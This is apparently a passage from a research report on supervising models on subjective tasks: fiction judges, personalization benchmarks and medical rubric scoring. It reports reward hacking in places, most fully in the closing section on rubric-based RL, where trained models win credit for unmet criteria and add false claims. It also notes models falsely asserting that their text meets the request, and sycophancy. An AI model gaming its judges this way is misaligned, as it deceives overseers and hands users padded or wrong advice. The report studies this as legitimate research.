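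The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs. Reward models trained on the votes reached 78%, while small open models without this training scored 56–60%. Asking a trained judge to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, although reasoning usually helps in mathematics. Cleaning the data also mattered, as a small reward model trained on more than a million loosely filtered pairs reached at most 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

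These models learned what one forum likes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. A literary editor might value other things. Luck also decided the vote totals in some pairs, so even an ideal judge would get some of them wrong. Because the highest possible accuracy is unknown, researchers can't tell how much of the remaining 22% is the judge's error.

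A trial with new stories gave some evidence that the training carried over. A trained reward model ranked 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 online workers who compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories generally agreed with the ranking. But the best and worst of 64 stories are easy to tell apart, whereas reinforcement learning depends on smaller differences between stories from a model trained on the reward model's scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses the LitBench test to compare reward models, and shows each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first story cannot affect the result.

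### Model judges that prefer model writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether model judges recognize expert writing in published papers. They removed one section from each of a set of computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

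The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well, even where a good author would have left most of that material out. Training a model against such a rubric would encourage the fluent, overstuffed prose that people call AI slop.

Li and colleagues therefore searched for instructions that would produce better rubrics. One model wrote rubrics, another revised the instructions, and the researchers kept the version of the instructions that gave human-written sections the largest lead over the model's. On five papers held out from this search, the average lead rose from −4.2 points to +2.76. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the new rubrics and repeated the search to find remaining faults.

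The model needed more than one round of training. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the first round raised its score to 11.0 on the rubrics it trained on, but its score on the next set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. After a second round, it scored at least 9.6 on all three sets, including one never used in training. On story continuations, a single round raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than every frontier model tested. On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to a weak judge during training.

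Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September with the claim "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence was 38 blind comparisons, in which the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. This is good evidence of improvement over a weak starting point. It does not establish that the trained model writes as well as people or other frontier models, because the researchers compared it with neither.

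The original finding about judges also depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the published section is better because an expert wrote it. They did not ask independent experts to compare it blind with the model's version, so some of the replacements may have been better. One result does support their rubrics. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers but only 0.37 for low-quality ones, a difference that would be less expected if the rubrics merely detected signs of human authorship.

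### Length, position and family

Model judges have biases that a writer can exploit. Li and colleagues found that models with no length limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe models adding long explanations that claim their text perfectly meets the user's request, even when it does not. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first of two texts about 60% of the time.

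Researchers can correct some of these biases by holding length constant and presenting each pair in both orders. Style is harder to control because it is part of what the judge should assess. After Li and colleagues trained their model on stories, its average sentence had 27 words, compared with 13 before training and 17 in the human originals. The rubric judge did not penalize the longer sentences. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation brought the average down to about 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

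A judge may also favour writing from its own model family. In the Meta study, the preference for AI text appeared in every combination of writer and judge, so such favouritism cannot explain all of it. With the learned rubrics, Meta's model, Muse Spark, scored human sections in held-out papers 1.35 points above its own writing, while GPT-5.6 put the human sections ahead by 1.79. Favouritism would produce a difference in this direction, but the two judges may instead use the scale differently. With rubrics written by a model that could see the human original, the leads were almost identical, at 2.51 and 2.49.

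Using a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it won't remove a preference that all the judges share. If every available model gives higher scores to stories with tidy endings, a panel of them will too.

### Rewarding stories for winning comparisons

Judges often find it easier to choose between two stories than to score each one consistently, so several training methods use comparisons as the reward. In *Writing-Zero*, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and a judge compares the others with it. An answer earns +1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 if it does not. The standard rises as the model improves, because the reference is one of the model's own answers.

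In *Tournament Style RL* the opponents stay the same throughout training. The researchers first collect and rank a small set of answers of varying quality. Each new answer faces all of them, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

reward = comparisons won / number of reference answers

The reward is the share of reference answers that a story beats, so a story that beats six of eight earns 0.75. One mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.125, whereas in *Writing-Zero* it can turn a win into a loss. The method produced better results than existing approaches on four subjective tasks, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. However, the reference answers must cover the relevant range of quality, because once a model beats all of them, the reward can't distinguish a good story from a better one.

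Another option is to rank the model's own answers against each other. *ArenaRL* (2026) turns the ranking into evenly spaced rewards, with the best of *N* answers at rank 0:

reward = 1 − rank / (*N* − 1)

With five stories, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The gap between first and second place is the same whether the winner is much better or only slightly better. Because each story competes only with others from the same model, the average reward also stays the same as the model improves. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which used group tournaments for long-form writing, warns that the reward curve cannot show when training has converged. The curve cannot show over-optimization either, so researchers need an outside judgment of quality.

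All these methods assume that counting wins is a reasonable way to combine opinions, but with fiction this can favour work that nobody dislikes. Suppose every reader gives a quiet story 6 points out of 10, while a stranger story gets 10 points from 40% of readers and 5 from the rest. The stranger story has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the quiet one wins 60% of comparisons. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves more generally that when rewards vary randomly, the option with the best win rate can have a lower average reward. A developer who trains on win rates would therefore favour the quiet story over the one that some readers love.

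Ranking stories also requires combining readers' tastes into a single order, which is not always possible. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no story is the overall favourite, and the winner of a knockout tournament depends on which two stories are compared first. A single model judge may hide such disagreements by applying one taste consistently.

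Comparisons do not correct a biased judge either. If the judge prefers longer stories, the longest story will tend to win every match.

### Stories that become alike

A judge who sees one story at a time cannot tell that the model has written nearly the same story for a hundred other people. If the judge likes stories about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from the dead, the model can earn high scores by using that plot in its response to every prompt. An editor who receives all hundred stories will not be satisfied, even though someone who reads only one may be.

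More accurate scores alone do not keep a model's stories varied. In Ye and Benton's experiments, variety declined even when the model trained directly on the expert's scores. A researcher who reports only the average score would count this training as a success until individual stories also got worse.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to preserve variety by gradually adding new judging criteria during training. A judge compares pairs of answers, and the changing criteria prevent the model from settling on one formula that always wins. Other methods stopped improving or collapsed within a few hundred steps, but this one kept improving beyond 1,000. Readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's about 70% of the time. Its outputs also remained varied as measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. But a model can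 have high entropy and still write many stories about the same subject in different words, so researchers should also compare plots, characters and themes across a set of stories.

### Is fiction too easy to supervise?

If Bowkis and colleagues are right that writing is easy to supervise, fiction is a poor proxy for tasks on which people make systematic mistakes, such as judging whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. A method that trains models efficiently on an editor's feedback could just as efficiently train them to repeat an alignment researcher's mistakes.

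Ye and Benton largely avoid this objection because they study a shortage of expert judgments rather than errors in them. Fiction suits that purpose well. Their results would be misleading only if someone used them to claim that the method also works when the experts are wrong.

A researcher could make fiction harder to supervise by training a model on general readers' choices and keeping expert ratings for the final evaluation. The general readers' average preference for prompted AI writing differed from the experts' in a consistent direction, so collecting more of their votes would not remove the difference. A training method would have to recover the experts' judgment from supervision that systematically differs from it, which is the situation that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Model judges could replace the general readers to reduce the cost.

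The analogy is limited because a general reader who enjoys a clichéd story is not wrong to enjoy it, while a researcher who believes that a deceptive model is honest is wrong. An experiment with fiction could show that a method moves a model from popular taste towards expert taste. It would not show that the method also moves a model from false beliefs towards true ones, because expert taste may be a convention that the model learned from reviews and writing guides.

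### Fiction and the six criteria

Researchers can easily withhold expert ratings, readers' votes or a strong model's scores from training, but they have to justify which one they choose. A strong model's scores are the cheapest, but their relation to human taste is the least certain. A small sample of expert comparisons at the end would help, provided the experts did not design the method and compared the trained model with good alternatives as well as with the model it started from.

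When people or model judges reward confident, polished writing over substance, their errors are similar to those supervisors make on a target such as advice. The errors of a small grader that merely has trouble imitating a larger one are not. Ye and Benton's unaided grader falls between these cases, because it starts with its own preferences and the model being trained learns to exploit them.

Training can improve fiction scores enough to compare methods, provided the reference scores are consistent. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 to 5 points, much less than the 39 points that training can add. General readers disagree with each other too much for a few of them to provide a consistent reference. Training adds more noise, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between their methods may be due to chance.

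There are many shortcuts, as the biases towards length and polish show. A model can also rely on memory when the reference is a published book. To limit this, Li and colleagues dropped story passages that a model could partly recite and favoured less widely read works by prize-winning authors.

General progress in AI does not raise all scores equally. Larger models predict Reddit votes better, but on Li and colleagues' story rubric, Claude Opus 5 scored 6.8 and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 5.9. Researchers can learn about training methods from a benchmark on which newer models do not automatically score higher, though its results may also reflect the peculiarities of its rubric.

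Ye and Benton's two settings, stories and research plans, offer a small test of whether results from fiction carry over to other tasks. Fine-tuning the grader worked best in both, but the ranking of the other methods changed. Giving each prompt its own grading examples recovered about 35% of the gap on stories and nothing on research plans. Automatically improving the writer's instructions recovered nothing on stories and 25% on plans. Ye and Benton changed the model as well as the task, so they cannot tell which caused the difference. Both settings used a Claude model as the expert, so the agreement on fine-tuning may show only that fine-tuning is a good way to copy such a model's judgment.

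## Personalization judged by the individual user

In personalization, developers try to fit a model's answers to each user, so the user's own taste is the standard. If Ana prefers a two-line answer to her question, no expert can overrule her. A reference judgment therefore exists for every user, even though no answer is right for all of them. In fiction, by contrast, a researcher has to decide whose taste counts.

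Training on everyone's judgments at once can throw this information away. Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same question and rate three possible answers out of 10:

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

A model trained to maximize the average rating gives Ana and Ben the medium answer, which neither would have chosen. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't solve the problem. Ana always picks the short answer over the long one and Ben does the opposite, so a reward model trained on both their choices gives the two answers the same score. A model given the user's identity could give each of them an answer they would rate 9.

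Real users seem to differ in which models they prefer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 by one statistical method and 0.43 by another. Both methods used the same users' votes, so the measured disagreement depends heavily on the method.

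### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get labels is to ask people to rate answers to their own questions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) did this with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant described what they wanted from an AI system and then had up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the person who gave it, so researchers can train a method on some of a person's conversations and test it on the rest.

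Other benchmarks use what people have already written or done. Salemi and colleagues introduced an early one, LaMP, in 2024. With this approach, researchers can hide the headline a journalist wrote for an article and ask a model to write one in the journalist's style. This requires no new ratings, but the journalist might have preferred a better headline to one that resembles their own. According to *HyperTrace* (2026), which reviews such benchmarks, some use reward model scores as labels. Zollo and colleagues' PersonalLLM (2025) is one of these.

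Researchers can also describe an imaginary person, called a persona, and ask which answer would suit that person. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) contains 8,298 human-annotated test cases of this kind. An annotator can judge whether an answer fits the description, but there is no real user to say whether they like it.

Invented users are more useful for checking whether an algorithm works at all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives each invented user a known preference and tests whether the method can recover it. For real users, it compares predictions based on a person's own profile with predictions based on a random stranger's. If the stranger's profile works just as well, the method has learned nothing specific to that person. Because a stranger's profile may be worse than no profile, a developer also needs a comparison with a model of the whole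 population, which the paper includes.

### How much personal data adds

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to try models trained on the original ratings. They trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings. They trained a second on the same ratings but also had it learn ten input vectors for each user, which go in front of that user's messages. Each user's vectors are a mixture of components shared by all users, so the model can draw on other people's data when someone has given few ratings. A third version had no such training and instead received a written description of the user. Participants talked to these three and the original model without knowing which was which.

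| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating relative to the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the two trained models did not differ reliably in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation.

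Length explains some of these results. Every additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the models given descriptions wrote the shortest answers. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues still found that the personalized model did better than the original, but much of the apparent harm from descriptions disappeared. They caution that larger models may make better use of a description. The pooled model may have fitted these participants unusually well, because its training data included their ratings and they may have asked similar questions when they returned.

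Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that personal information helped even less when they used the original PRISM ratings to predict which of two answers a person had preferred. A simple model of the whole population was right 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information, such as a person's written comments on other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the population added 1.11 points without any personal information.

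People in the dataset had lasting differences in taste. Longer answers received higher ratings on average, with an effect of 0.23 on the scale that Chen and colleagues used, but this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to identify who those people are. Estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half, and the correlation was just as low when the researchers simulated people with real differences of the estimated size.

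Personal models did better in an experiment with more data and simpler choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 participants in the analysis each made 60 choices per session over at least three sessions. Small neural networks trained on one person's choices predicted that person's decisions better than a language model trained on everyone's choices. The models also differed in type, so the extra personal data may not explain the whole difference.

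A developer could collect more data by inferring preferences from users' behaviour instead of asking for ratings, but users may object. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of passive methods at 53 out of 100, compared with 74 for methods based on their explicit judgments or stated preferences.

### Users who change their answers

A single recorded choice may not reliably show what a user prefers, even though the user is the authority on their own preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later and picked the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

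These figures limit how accurate any prediction can be. If a user picks their usual favourite with probability *p* on each occasion, independently of the last, then:

agreement between two choices = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 68% gives a *p* of 0.8, so even a model that always predicted each user's usual favourite would match only 80% of their recorded choices. The limit is lower if users waver more over some pairs than others, and it falls to 68% if they are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. These limits are rough because they come from only 75 repeated comparisons. But a method with 70% accuracy may be close to the best possible, and researchers who measure the performance gap recovered against a ceiling of 100% would underrate it.

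Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in PRISM. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where someone gives a rating without having an opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A rating of the reply to "Hello" is a non-attitude. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive another, so a rating of it can be a constructed preference. Among 44 exact repetitions with large differences in score, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.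 A developer might discard non-attitudes but still learn something from constructed preferences.

Inconsistency can also bias an average. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Even if it would, removing them is of limited use for personalization, because an assistant still has to serve people who rate inconsistently.

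Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal a firmer preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. However, they were judging unfamiliar answers to other people's questions, and might pay more attention to answers to their own.

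### Judging on a user's behalf

Real users are slow and expensive to consult, so many researchers ask a language model to predict what a user would like. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found low and inconsistent agreement between such predictions and people's actual preferences, partly because the personas describing the users contained too little information. When the researchers kept only the judgments the model rated as highly certain, agreement on two-option questions rose above 80%, but this filtering leaves out the users whose tastes are hardest to guess.

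A judge with access to a user's history may still predict that user's preferences poorly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 was given relevant personal information but predicted only 58% of clear preferences correctly, when always choosing the impersonal answer would have been right 55% of the time. It picked the personalized answer in 67% of pairs, while users did so in 45%. Training against this judge would therefore encourage a model to mention personal details more often than users want. When the answering model was instructed to use such details aggressively, users preferred the impersonal answer by 49% to 35%.

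A reward model trained on other participants' choices did better, at 72.8%. It scored each pair on features such as length and whether assumptions about the user were justified, using the same weights for everyone. It learned what people in general want an assistant to do with personal information, but not how individuals differ.

Model judges are more reliable when they only have to check whether an answer follows a preference the user has stated. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.85 between a model judge and the majority vote of four researchers on 200 examples. But an answer can follow a request for brevity and still leave out what the user needed.

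Simulated users can also hold whole conversations. In the PRISM-X experiment, GPT-4o played each participant, using their background, values and stated wishes. It identified the participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time when shown their real conversations with all four, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. Chance would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

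The simulations were much better at estimating how popular each model was overall, with correlations of 0.98 or more, because many errors about individuals cancel out in an average. Even so, the version given the real conversations ranked the personalized and pooled models in the wrong order, and a study of personalization depends on that comparison.

Giving a simulator a persona also encourages it to stereotype someone from a few facts. GPT-4o repeated demographic details and stated preferences much more often than the real participants did, and its conversations were less varied, especially on emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues did not measure stereotyping directly, but demographics are a weak guide to what someone wants. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, adding demographics and experience with AI to the population model made its predictions slightly worse.

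Other comparisons with real people have found further errors in simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that AI agents did worse on the hardest tasks with simulated users than with real American users, but better on moderate tasks. Because the error changes direction with difficulty, researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

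*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated study with real participants and got very different results. Biases in GPT-4o caused some of the difference, but people also settled for text that was good enough, so their edits did not always show what they would have liked best.

### From preferences to values

Suppose a man asks for help with a message to his brother after an argument. He may pick the draft that takes his side, which is a momentary choice. A week later he may wish he had sent something calmer, which is closer to a considered preference. He may also hold the moral view that humiliating a relative is wrong, however satisfying it feels. A system trained on his first choice learns only which draft appealed to him while he was angry.

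In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how approval changes with experience. In a four-week trial, they assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. People rated the two kinds of model as equally helpful throughout. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, although people had become sadder about ending their conversations. Ratings from the first session alone would therefore have overstated how much people liked the relationship-seeking versions later. Even the later ratings were immediate reactions rather than the result of careful reflection.

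People's general statements about what they want don't reliably match their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help, but urgency had almost no relation to when they chose it. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they choose may come from how researchers measure it. In PRISM, people who said they valued factual answers did not give noticeably higher ratings to answers with more names and numbers. But Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Counting names and numbers is a crude measure of factuality, and it can make people look inconsistent when they are responding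 to something it misses.

What people write about how they want an AI to behave may not reflect careful thought. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that PRISM participants wrote an average of only 40 words on the subject, and describes their answers as "top of mind". Two years later, 92% of those who returned for PRISM-X agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This suggests some stability, but the researchers showed them the old statement before asking, and Wu's swapped answers suggest that people readily accept a position presented as their own.

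Asking users to reflect could bring researchers closer to their considered preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a guided conversation in which a language model helps users work out what they value and turn it into preferences for an AI system. However, the conversation may also change what users say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that up to ten minutes of conversation with an AI temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than in a non-interactive AI condition. A developer would need to check whether preferences expressed in a reflective conversation last after it ends.

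With moral views, researchers must also decide which changes a model should follow. In the kidney experiment, participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs. Some gradually came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have become clearer about what mattered, or they may have grown tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes that come from greater clarity and ignore those that come from fatigue, but researchers cannot distinguish the two from choices alone. They would also need to ask participants for their reasons, and self-reports have their own difficulties.

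These studies show that approval can change with experience and that what people say can differ from what they choose. They can't show how often someone's choices conflict with their moral views, because none of them measured a momentary choice, a considered preference and a moral view about the same question in the same people.

### A good test of sparse feedback

Personalization is a good domain for studying how to learn from sparse, noisy, and subjective feedback, which comes from the people the system is meant to serve. Researchers can train a method on a user's first few conversations and test it against the user's later choices, which they withhold from training. They don't have to decide what a good answer would be for everyone. A method that could infer what a user wants after six conversations could be useful on many other tasks where feedback is scarce.

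The domain is much less informative when the user is mistaken about the target. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, and a personalized model that gives the reassuring answer will score well. In the usual design, the same person provides the training labels and the reference judgment, so a method can reproduce all of their mistakes without lowering its score. That design leaves out the hard-to-supervise tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

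Researchers could expose some of these mistakes by training a model on people's ratings after their first conversation, then testing it against the same people's withheld judgments after a month of use. The four-week trial suggests that the two would differ systematically for relationship-seeking behaviour. A method would then have to predict which behaviours lose their appeal, rather than copy the first rating. Considered preferences would be an even better reference, if researchers could elicit them without changing them.

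The small benefit from personal data makes personalized methods hard to compare. When personalization adds 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, only a very large experiment can distinguish a modest difference between two such methods from noise. Collecting more judgments per person would help, as would repeating comparisons to measure how consistent each user is.

A method can also gain approval without learning anything about the individual. Training on PRISM made models more verbose and more sycophantic, and participants rewarded both. These changes would look like successful personalization if a personalized model were compared with the original model. A single model trained on the same ratings, pooled across users, is a fairer baseline because it can learn the same habits.

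General progress in AI may raise scores on some of these benchmarks more than on others. Larger models did better on *PersonaFeedback*, where the persona is explicit. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognize personal preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66–75% depending on the subject, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 63–67%. Scale alone did not make up for the missing knowledge of the user, so a better method could still raise scores.

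Evidence about other domains is limited. Both trained models in PRISM-X kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject missing from their training data. But participants still judged chat answers by how much they liked them. The experiment did not test whether the method that best predicts a user's preferences would also learn best from a few expert judgments about medical or career advice.

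## Open-ended advice judged by rubrics and by outcomes

So far this report has treated career advice as a target that other tasks stand in for, but researchers also study advice directly. An adviser has to judge what suits a person from only what that person has mentioned, and it may take months or years to learn whether the advice was good. No single measurement covers all of this. Some researchers ask experts to list what a good answer should contain, and others compare a model's advice with the judgment of a crowd. Companies can observe the advice their assistants give in ordinary use, and a few trials have followed people after they received advice. These methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same kind of advice.

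### Turning physicians' views into points

Cotra introduced sandwiching with questions about health, and experts have since worked out detailed ways to score the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional asks a model for help. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the answers, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each one:

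score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from tests of their own medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
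| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the clinician to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call the emergency team, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. The 20-point difference reflects the physicians' view that this omission is dangerous.

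*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the official method lets a single answer score below zero and limits only the average to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' version raises each negative score to zero, so a dangerous answer counts the same as a useless one. Under either method, the average can hide dangerous answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average.

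*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two judges. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness caused little of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Researchers could remove a little of the noise by writing fuller cases, but these would be less like the target domain, because people who ask for advice often leave things out.

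Agreement among physicians would still not establish that patients get better. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares the criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. It conservatively estimates that guidelines support 86% of the clinical criteria. A high score on that benchmark is therefore good evidence that an answer follows accepted practice, but not evidence of what happened to people who received it.

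### Training on the points

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used criteria like these to train a model in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). For about 20,000 medical questions, they had GPT-4o turn the reference answer into a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An essential criterion requires the dose in the reference answer, about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. If the reference answer had the wrong dose, the model would learn it.

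In one version, a judge ruled on each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted results. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to set well.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others.

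| How the judge scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric made without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than a simple rating against a reference answer, so much of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference. Turning that knowledge into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the model's, which suggests that a developer could pay experts to write good answers and have a model write the criteria.

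In their main medical experiment, rubric training improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to plain ratings. But GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the trained models, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge's errors would also have scored well on the test. A separate experiment on science questions avoids this problem by using GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, on which rubric training brought a relative gain of up to 7%.

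### How models game a rubric

A model can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it has not met. It can also meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge. Three frontier models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

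With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% later, weighted by importance. The judge often gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or only implied the required claim. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15–21% of new credits, and the share did not grow.

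The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's criteria, and it stopped narrowing around when the panel's scores peaked. Within each run, the correlation between the two measures was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to detect faults in the rubric.

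A stronger judge did not fix faulty rubrics either. Three judge models given the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. A model can therefore raise its score by adding claims, including false ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, but 76% of their weight still rewards inclusion. Li and colleagues found the same incentive in rubrics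 for scientific papers, where it produced overstuffed prose.

No physicians settled the disagreement between the two sets of verdicts, and the judges without a rubric may have missed useful detail. But model judges usually favour longer answers, so that bias can't easily explain why these judges preferred the shorter originals.

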